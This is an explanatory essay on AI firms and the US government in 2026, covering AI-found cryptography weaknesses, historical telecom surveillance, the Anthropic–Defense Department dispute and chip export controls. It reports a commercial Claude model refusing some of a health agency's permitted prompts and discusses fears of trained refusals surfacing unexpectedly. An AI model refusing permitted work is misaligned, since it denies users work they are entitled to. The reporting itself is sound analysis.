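Both companies were preparing to sell stock, and a warning that a product is dangerously capable also advertises it. However, outsiders can check some of the evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither threatened any system in use, so Anthropic could publish the details.

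### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Much of the internet's security depends on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers set up a secure connection without first sharing a secret key. Older public-key methods rely on mathematical problems that a powerful quantum computer could solve. Governments and companies have therefore been moving to "post-quantum" methods, which rely on different problems.

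On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the new post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers judged the attack impractical. Two days later, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA* that American AI companies had disclosed other discoveries, which affected some cryptography already in use. They did not name the companies or the algorithms.

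The NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to post-quantum methods faster. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked this advice to the attack that Anthropic had just published. That was a reasonable guess, but the British government and then the companies said the advice and the attack were unrelated.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to make public and when. They were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and had restricted access to the findings.

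Anthropic and OpenAI also said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. Both companies still moved up their own switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. An attack that is too difficult for today's criminals can still be a good reason to replace a system, because the replacement may take years.

The British government had confirmed the main facts on December 3. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." Whitehouse said the discovery concerned algorithms currently in use and that his agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. He did not expect criminals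 to be able to exploit it. About 70 percent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, and the agency kept its timetable, under which the most important systems should switch by the end of 2030.

The public got the news last and in pieces. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that academic cryptographers were mostly silent and that people who knew the details were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy. Others tried to work out from the NSA's advice which algorithms were affected. One software developer inferred that a common family of cryptographic methods might be open to attack without a quantum computer, but neither the government nor the companies had confirmed this by December 5.

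Secrecy about the details also caused problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and that the price of Bitcoin plunged. The companies and the administration coordinated their December 5 statements partly to calm people. Soghoian worries that a rushed migration could take important systems offline.

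### From military requirement to company discovery

When the armed forces paid for early computers and chips, they usually had a use in mind, such as breaking a particular code or guiding a missile. They therefore knew what the technology was for before the companies did, although the companies knew more about how to build it.

Frontier AI companies often find out what a model can do after making it. Engineers train the model on a very wide range of material and tasks, then test it to see what it has learned. In 2026 two private companies told the government's codebreakers about weaknesses they had found without an order from anyone.

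This lets the company decide first whom to tell. On December 5 the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said it was critical that AI companies act responsibly "as they committed" in an agreement with the White House. His appeal suggests that the government was relying heavily on the companies' cooperation. If Anthropic or OpenAI had kept quiet, officials might have learned of the weaknesses only when another company or a foreign government found them.

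The government has more expertise here than it had when it relied on AT&T's account of the telephone network. The NSA employs many mathematicians, and Whitehouse was confident enough to call the discovery valid. But the American agencies wrote that they had assessed the threat "in consultation with these technology companies."

The government can still set requirements for cryptography through its purchases, even though it cannot set them for the AI models that found the weaknesses. As Otto explains, new purchases for national security systems must use post-quantum algorithms from January 1, 2027. An executive order had already moved the general federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Suppliers that want government business have to follow these rules.

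### Has this happened before?

Private researchers have discovered things the military wanted before, as the transistor shows. Public-key cryptography, however, was discovered first inside government. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency, had reached the basic idea by 1970, and in 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a close equivalent of the now widely used RSA method. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised RSA the next year. GCHQ kept its work secret until 1997, so for two decades nearly everyone thought the academics had been first.

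IBM provides an even closer precedent. In 1974, while designing a cipher that became a US government standard, its researchers discovered a powerful way of attacking codes, now known as differential cryptanalysis. The NSA already knew about the technique and wanted it kept secret. IBM strengthened the cipher against the attack and, in consultation with the government, withheld the technique. It publicly explained what it had known only in 1994, several years after academics had discovered the technique independently.

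Soghoian asks whether the NSA also knew about the weaknesses that the AI companies found in 2026. If it did, and kept quiet to exploit them, it left everyone else to plan a slower migration than they needed. Whitehouse's remark that the discovery was new is only weak evidence against this, because he had learned of it from the Americans and referred questions to the NSA about who had made it. An agency that had been using such a weakness for years would also have good reason not to admit it.

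The claim that AI companies learn first is therefore safe only when limited to the capabilities of their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to know what their unreleased models could do, but people without access to classified information cannot tell whether the companies were also the first to know that the cryptography was weak.

The transistor was a single invention, so the military needed to hear about it only once. AI companies produce new models every few months, and each may have abilities that the last one lacked. Frazier and Rozenshtein propose that the government use its power under the Defense Production Act to survey the companies every quarter about their most capable models, including those they use only internally. The surveys would make disclosure depend less on the companies' goodwill, but would still miss any abilities the companies had not yet thought to test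 for. Officials could look for those only if they had access to the models themselves.

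## Intelligence and military use, from telephone companies to AI firms

An agency that gets access to a model still has to agree with the company on how it may use the model. In 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic failed to agree and went to court. Telephone and telegraph companies had faced a simpler version of this problem when intelligence agencies wanted copies of the messages on their lines. The companies had to decide whether to hand them over, usually without knowing how the agencies would use them.

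### Project SHAMROCK

In August 1945 the Army asked the main international telegraph companies to keep giving it copies of telegrams, as they had under wartime censorship. ITT refused at first but gave in after Western Union agreed, because it did not want to be the only company not cooperating. RCA also agreed. The NSA later inherited the program, code-named SHAMROCK, which lasted until May 1975.

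The Church Committee, a Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, found that telegraph companies had given the government copies of most international telegrams leaving the United States. The companies had feared from the start that this was illegal. In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured them that the Truman administration would protect them from prosecution, though he could not speak for later administrations. His successor repeated the assurance in 1949. The committee found no sign that the companies asked for another assurance in the program's remaining 26 years.

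At first the government mainly wanted the coded telegrams of foreign governments. In the 1960s companies began storing messages on magnetic tape, which NSA computers could search. The agency then used the program to pick out messages about Americans on a watch list, including opponents of the Vietnam War. In the program's last years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The NSA never told the companies that it was reading Americans' messages, and they apparently never asked. New technology had allowed the NSA to use the telegrams very differently from what the companies agreed to in 1945, without having to renegotiate.

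### Court orders, wiretaps and immunity

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 set up a secret court to approve surveillance inside the United States. To get an order, the government generally had to show probable cause that its target was a foreign power or a foreign power's agent. The court could order a telephone company to help, the government had to pay for the help, and a company that obeyed was safe from lawsuits. A company could also help without an order if the attorney general certified in writing that the law didn't require one. Companies now had a good reason to refuse requests that came without an order or a certification, since they could be liable for helping.

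The 1978 law specified when companies had to help but not how to build their networks. By the 1990s the FBI worried that digital switching would make wiretaps impossible. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 therefore required carriers to design their networks so that they could carry out authorized wiretaps, though it did not let officials dictate a particular design. Congress authorized $500 million to help pay for changing existing equipment, and a court could fine a carrier up to $10,000 a day for not complying. The required access also created a security risk. In 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported that Chinese hackers inside American telephone networks had copied some information that police had requested under court orders.

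In December 2005 *The New York Times* revealed that President George W. Bush had let the NSA intercept some Americans' international communications without court orders. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, then came forward with company documents about a locked room in an AT&T building in San Francisco. The documents described equipment that split the light in fiber-optic cables and sent a copy of the internet traffic into the room. Klein knew how the cables were connected but not what the NSA did with the copies.

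Customers sued AT&T, and in July 2006 a federal judge, Vaughn Walker, refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that no reasonable company could have believed the alleged program was legal. Congress then passed the FISA Amendments Act of 2008, which required courts to dismiss such suits if the attorney general certified, for example, that the company had received a written request saying that the president had authorized the activity and that officials had determined it was lawful. Walker dismissed this and dozens of similar lawsuits in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the companies' immunity in 2011.

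The 2008 law also let officials direct companies to help monitor foreigners abroad under procedures that the secret court approved once a year, without a separate order for each target. A company could challenge such a directive in court. Yahoo had already challenged one under a temporary 2007 law and lost, after the government sought fines of $250,000 a day.

### Qwest's refusal

Qwest, the local telephone company in 14 western states, refused an NSA request for customers' calling records. Its chief executive at the time, Joseph Nacchio, asked whether the government had a warrant or other legal authority, according to a 2006 statement by his lawyer. The lawyer said Nacchio learned that the government had none and did not want to go to the surveillance court. Nacchio concluded that handing over the records would violate telecommunications law, and Qwest kept refusing until he left in June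 2002, the lawyer said.

While defending himself against insider trading charges, Nacchio claimed that the NSA had punished Qwest by withholding contracts. A jury convicted him in 2007, but the judge had excluded the classified evidence, so the trial never tested his claim. It is therefore uncertain whether the refusal hurt Qwest. Qwest's example does show that a large carrier could refuse and stay in business, and by refusing, Qwest avoided having to depend on Congress to protect it from lawsuits.

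### How a model reaches a classified network

A telephone company already had the messages that the NSA wanted. An AI company has to get its product onto the government's networks first, and the most detailed public account of how this works comes from Anthropic's lawsuit. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that Anthropic, which he heads, was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified networks. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

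The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the steps for approving Claude for the department's use. Anthropic needed a Top Secret facility clearance, which it got after 18 months of vetting. Claude needed separate approval to run on government cloud systems. Anthropic then gave the model to the department or one of its main contractors. Cloud providers and the department tested it for security and checked its answers to realistic prompts before approving it for use.

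Anthropic made a version of Claude called Claude Gov for national security customers. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed work that the commercial policy restricted, such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic has little control over Claude Gov once it is running:

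- Anthropic can't see the department's prompts or observe directly how the department uses the model.
- A monitoring tool scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the tool can't block anything.
- Anthropic can't alter the model or shut it down. To change Claude's behavior, it has to train a new model, which the department tests before using.

The ban on the two uses was therefore only a promise in a contract, and Anthropic might never have found out if the department had broken it on a classified network.

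A model's training can still limit its use when no one at the company is monitoring it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic had not intended these refusals for the agency, and it worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. The court saw no evidence of malice or negligence.

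### What the two sides wanted

In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei gave different reasons for objecting to surveillance and to autonomous weapons. He argued that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He thought Claude could not conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes could be grave. His objection to autonomous weapons was partly technical, and better models might one day resolve that part, but a more capable model would strengthen his objection to surveillance, which was mostly about the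 law.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a meeting on December 4, 2025 that if they needed an exception to a restriction, they would have to call the company in real time. Having to make such a call in combat would be a serious problem, but Michael was describing an offer to relax restrictions that would otherwise have been even tighter. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other role in operational decisions.

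Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an unsigned report that quotes the later appeals ruling at length, says the media reports in the court record concerned the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3 and named Palantir as the contractor. The administrative record does not show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Before the department acted against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

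### From ultimatum to blacklisting

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities." He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department's partners and other agencies, or the department might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

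Amodei refused publicly on February 26. In his statement, he called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. They are not quite contradictory, since a military can depend on a product and distrust its maker, which is one reason it asks for second sources. But the remedies conflict, because one would remove Claude from military systems and the other would keep it there.

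On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

The department recorded its reasons afterward in a four-page memo dated March 2. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He also cited the company's insistence on its terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received a letter about it the next day. That morning Michael e-mailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

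In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied on March 5 that the letter applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of defense contracts. The government later retreated in court from Hegseth's broader ban. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend advised clients in April that the broader ban had no legal effect, so defense contractors could still buy Claude for other work.

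### The agreements with other companies

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work within hours of the break. OpenAI (2026) listed three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two closely resemble the restrictions Anthropic had refused to drop.

The companies planned to enforce their limits differently. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* explains that OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, not on equipment in the field, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. OpenAI also runs the safety software and says it keeps "full discretion" over it. That should make OpenAI's limits easier to enforce than a promise about a model the company can't see. It also gives OpenAI more day-to-day control than Anthropic had, which weakens the department's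 argument that Anthropic's technical control made it dangerous.

Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo of February 27, which *The Information* published and the government later cited in court. He was criticizing a competitor that had just taken over his company's business, and outsiders can't see how the safeguards work on a classified network. OpenAI said it opposed the designation of Anthropic and had asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI lab.

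Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised the concerns it had. Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems. These alternatives made Anthropic easier for the department to replace than AT&T's long-distance network would have been in 1981.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because the department had relied on two laws, which different courts review.

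| | 2010 procurement law (section 3252) | 2018 supply-chain law (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct at issue | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also includes "manipulation" of a product |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, September 25, 2026 |
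| Result | Designation set aside | Designation still in force |

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and in August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was its distrust of the company. Lin also pointed to the government's continuing talks with Anthropic about Mythos, which the NSA had reportedly begun using in April. She thought that officials who really feared sabotage would not have held those talks.

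The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the department and in April refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a war.

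In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled that a company could be a supply-chain risk under the 2018 law even if it had no bad motive. Anthropic couldn't change a model already on a military network, but Katsas reasoned that the company shaped each new version through training and that the department could not keep using old versions forever. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from doing national security work.

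Lin and Katsas were partly looking at different periods. Lin focused on the period during an operation, when Anthropic could apparently do nothing to the model. Katsas was concerned about the next model, over which Anthropic had nearly complete control. His concern is reasonable, but it applies to every AI supplier. The department could also test a new Claude model and reject it, though a test might miss a refusal that appeared only in unusual circumstances.

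Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the words around it, such as "sabotage," and concluded that the law covered deceptive subversion, not a contractor that openly enforced its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggested it had other threats in mind.

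The two courts disagreed most directly about free speech. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces passages in which Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the department kept expanding its business with the company. The department acted only after Anthropic rejected the contract term. This timing is good evidence that the refusal set off the dispute, but the refusal is less convincing as a complete explanation because Michael's memo also listed Anthropic's behavior in the press among the reasons the risk had grown.

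On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued in its petition that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Unless the court agrees to rehear the case, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work.

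### Messages and models

The telegraph companies gave the NSA messages, and NSA analysts decided what they meant. An AI model does part of the analyst's work. It can summarize intercepted messages, recommend a target or, with the right tools, act without waiting for instructions. Its maker therefore influences how the agency reaches its conclusions, even if nobody at the company sees them. AT&T's weapons work is a closer precedent than its telephone service, although a missile, unlike an AI model, could not refuse a target.

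SHAMROCK and the San Francisco room exposed the communications of the companies' own customers, who could complain of a broken duty and sometimes sue. Someone whom the military watches or attacks with Claude's help probably has no relationship with Anthropic and may never learn that Claude was used. AI companies may therefore face less pressure from lawsuits than AT&T did, in which case the limits they set on such use depend more on the opinions of their managers and employees.

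Congress eventually passed several laws specifying when a telephone company had to help with surveillance, who had to approve it and when the company was protected from lawsuits. No comparable procedure determined what Anthropic owed the Defense Department in early 2026, and the two sides were trying to settle similar questions in a few contract clauses.

Qwest's refusal is an imperfect precedent for Anthropic's. According to his lawyer, Nacchio refused because he thought the request was illegal, and he wanted the government to go to court. Anthropic refused uses that might be legal, which is a much bigger claim for a supplier to make. The cases are closer on surveillance than on weapons, because Amodei complained that surveillance law had not caught up with the technology.

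### The case for the government's terms

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off money, but they have no such power over Anthropic's managers. Someone also has to decide what a term such as "mass surveillance" means in hard cases. If the company decides, it gets a say in secret operations that it knows little about, and it will struggle to judge them if it can't see how the military uses its model.

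Military planners also need to know beforehand whether a tool will work. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" by reserving control over lawful uses of an essential product. This argument is stronger for refusals trained into a model than for contract terms, because officers can read a contract and plan around it but may discover a trained refusal only when they urgently need an answer.

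SHAMROCK also gives little reason to rely on companies to protect the public. Three companies could have stopped the program at any time in thirty years, and none did. The limits came from a Senate investigation and a law.

### The case for a supplier's right to refuse

SHAMROCK weakens the government's case just as much. The government ran the program in secret for decades, so voters had no chance to object. In the 2000s, officials again told companies that a secret program was lawful. A judge doubted that it was, and Congress later protected the companies. In practice, "all lawful uses" means the uses that the government's own lawyers consider lawful, at least until a court or Congress finds out about them. A supplier's refusal can force an argument before a secret program starts.

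AI also removes a practical limit on surveillance. NSA computers could select telegrams in the 1970s, but people had to read them. A model can read millions of messages and connect what it finds about each person. Amodei reasonably worried that rules written for human analysts would allow much more than the people who wrote them expected.

A supplier may also know better than its customer when a product is likely to fail. If a manufacturer says its engine isn't safe for aircraft, a buyer who disagrees can find another engine. Anthropic made a similar claim about using its models in autonomous weapons, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

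A company may refuse the government's terms, but it has no right to keep the contract. Lin agreed that the department could choose any AI vendor it liked. The department could also reasonably keep Claude out of contractors' military systems, because otherwise it would still depend on Anthropic indirectly. Neither point justifies cutting the company off from unrelated business, and the government did not defend that ban in court. If the government can punish a refusal this way, other suppliers may accept terms they consider dangerous.

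Letting each side walk away works only while the military has an acceptable alternative. OpenAI said several leading labs generally shared its three prohibitions. If every capable supplier refused the same use, the government would have to give up that use, build its own model or force a company to provide one.

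## Government control over AI chips and model releases

A defense contract covers only the military's own use of AI. The Commerce Department can restrict other users through export licenses. Since 2022 the department has limited sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and in June 2026 it used the same body of law to take two American models off the market for 18 days.

### How officials measure a chip

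The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rates AI chips by "total processing performance," or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

The H200, a chip from leading designer Nvidia, can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same rating. Like the MTOPS figure for supercomputers, TPP measures theoretical speed.

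The first rules, issued in October 2022, required a license to export a chip to China if it reached 4,800 on this scale and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. The second condition was included because companies train large models on thousands of connected chips. But Nvidia was soon selling Chinese customers the H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chip but had slower connections, so it didn't need a license. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

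Access Partnership's *Access Alert* explains that BIS dropped the connection speed test a year later and added a test of performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now needs a license if its density reaches 5.92. This prevents manufacturers from avoiding the license requirement by selling several small, fast chips in place of one large one.

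### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The United States had long refused to sell advanced technology to the Chinese military. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains why the 2022 rules also covered civilian companies. Under China's policy of "military-civil fusion," the armed forces can use the best commercial AI, so a ban on military buyers alone would have had little effect. The main changes since then have gone in both directions:

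- In October 2023, besides changing the performance test, BIS extended its controls on chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. It also began to require licenses for chips going to Chinese companies outside China.
- In December 2024 it added 140 companies and other organizations in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to its list of restricted buyers, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* reports.
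- In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* would have required licenses for chips almost everywhere and added a control on the weights of some advanced models whose makers keep them private. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.
- In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would deny licenses to sell China chips such as the H200. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it now considers each application separately if the exporter meets strict conditions.

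One condition for H200 sales caps shipments of the chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to US customers (Federal Register, 2026). If Nvidia shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could seek permission to ship up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The exporter must also certify that US buyers will not run short.

Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule also raised doubts about whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia needed licenses. On May 31, 2026, BIS published guidance saying that they still did (BIS, 2026). A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the requirement had been in place since 2023. But many people had thought otherwise for a year, and according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, it is unclear how many chips were exported in that time. The guidance did not require legitimate data centers to stop using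 chips they already had.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company could also use Nvidia's chips without buying any, by renting them over the internet from a data center in the United States or another country. The chips stay where they are, and only the customer's data and results cross the border. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that selling computing power over the internet was not an export. BIS repeated that view in 2014.

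The lack of export controls on renting computing power probably mattered little in 2009. By the 2020s, American export rules blocked Chinese AI companies from buying the best chips but let them rent the same ones. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company under American restrictions, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips.

Congress tried to give BIS clearer authority over rented computing. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The House passed a new version on January 12, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items over the internet. Industry groups and some foreign governments objected to such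 a broad power.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS issued the rule without waiting for the Senate. Its press release, BIS (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes Bloomberg as saying that the rule followed closer scrutiny of chip exports after an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia.

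The rule took effect on November 19. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere abroad if it knows that the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies if a company's ultimate parent is based there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP in total:

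12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200 chips

The limit would be about 330 chips for B200s, which are from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation and have a TPP of about 36,000 each. Both chip counts are small for a company that trains frontier models.

BIS anticipated several ways around the threshold. It counts data centers as one if their operator links them to share work. The rule applies even if a data center takes on Chinese customers only after receiving its chips, and it covers American chips built into foreign equipment, however small their share of its value. A data center that was already providing this much computing power to such companies must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or risk losing future shipments. Exporters also need licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has an American parent.

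A Chinese company could still rent 700 H200s in each of ten unconnected data centers without crossing the threshold in any of them. It could use those chips to answer customers' questions, but training one large model on them would be hard because chips have to exchange data constantly during training. The rule would therefore probably restrict training more than everyday use.

The rule relies heavily on what exporters know about a data center's customers, but a renter can hide behind another company, much as buyers of supercomputers could name a false end user. The rule also applies to chip exports, so it does not clearly reach a data center in the United States that rents to a Chinese company. Wiley says BIS has narrowed its old position on remote access but not abandoned it. The Remote Access Security Act would still matter here.

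China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### The defense bill

Congress may also restrict chip sales through the defense authorization bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers wanted to add three measures aimed at China to the bill. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and neither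 chamber had voted on it.

The most important measure is the AI Overwatch Act, which would prohibit sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. This would prevent the administration from extending its H200 policy to newer chips during that period. The MATCH Act would press allies to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones.

The Chip Security Act, which deals with smuggling, would give the Commerce Department a year to require some way of verifying where exported chips are, such as a signal from the chip or periodic visits to the data center. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner can move smuggled chips before a scheduled inspection. Rehman acknowledges having no legal background, but the objection is sensible. American officials had a similar problem when they inspected supercomputers in China.

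### What the controls have done so far

Chinese companies have kept building advanced models, and some have found ways around the controls. CSIS reports that several Chinese AI companies got chips through intermediaries, and that another, SenseTime, has been accused of buying banned AI components the same way. These workarounds make it hard to tell how much the controls have slowed the release of new models, because a company's progress may depend on chips it was not supposed to have.

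Smuggling is hard to measure because successful smugglers leave few records. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei, China's best-known AI chip maker, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If both figures were about right, smugglers may have brought in about 70 percent as many AI chips in 2024 as Huawei could make in 2025, and of better quality.

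Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* says US export controls have widened the gap in computing power between the United States and China. Introl sells data-center services and is not a neutral source, but the claim is plausible because American companies can buy as many of the best chips as they can afford, while Chinese companies have to rent them, smuggle them or use less capable ones.

At first, suppliers lost less to the controls than they gained from the rapid growth of the AI market. Nvidia's annual reports show sales to China, including Hong Kong, rising from $5.8 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $17.1 billion two years later. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21 percent to 13 percent over the same period. Like the decline in the American share of the satellite market, this had several causes, including much faster growth elsewhere. In April 2025 the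 U.S. government required a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, and the company took a charge of $4.5 billion.

### Do controls slow China's AI companies or help its chipmakers?

One reason to think export controls could slow rivals is that few companies can design or manufacture the best AI chips, and nearly all of them depend on American technology. In 2022 China had no equivalent chips of its own, so a buyer that Nvidia refused could not simply go to another maker, whereas satellite buyers could. Substitutes also take years to develop because a country needs chipmaking equipment and experienced engineers as well as designs.

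Chinese companies then rented chips abroad or paid smugglers for them, which gives this argument some support. They would have had little reason to do either if they could have bought equally good chips at home. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls rented computing "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers. It also warns that selling H200s to China gives Chinese companies more computing power to develop frontier models.

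The case against the controls depends on the learning curve. An American ban can help Huawei much as early military orders helped American chipmakers in the 1960s. Chinese companies that would have preferred Nvidia's better chips have to buy Chinese ones, even without pressure from Beijing, and each order gives the manufacturer money and experience.

But Chinese chipmakers can benefit from the extra demand created by the chip controls only if they can make enough chips to meet it. The controls on chipmaking equipment are supposed to stop them from using that demand to catch up. This makes the equipment controls at least as important as the chip controls in the long run, and they depend more on allies, especially the Netherlands and Japan. If those countries keep selling the equipment to China, a strict ban on Nvidia's chips could speed up the growth of China's chip industry instead of slowing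 it.

The H200 policy is a compromise between these arguments. Chinese companies that can buy a fairly good American chip have less reason to support a domestic one, but they also get more computing power immediately. The policy makes the most sense if the United States cares more about China's chip industry in ten years than about Chinese AI models next year. People who expect AI to advance very quickly have reason to give more weight to next year's models.

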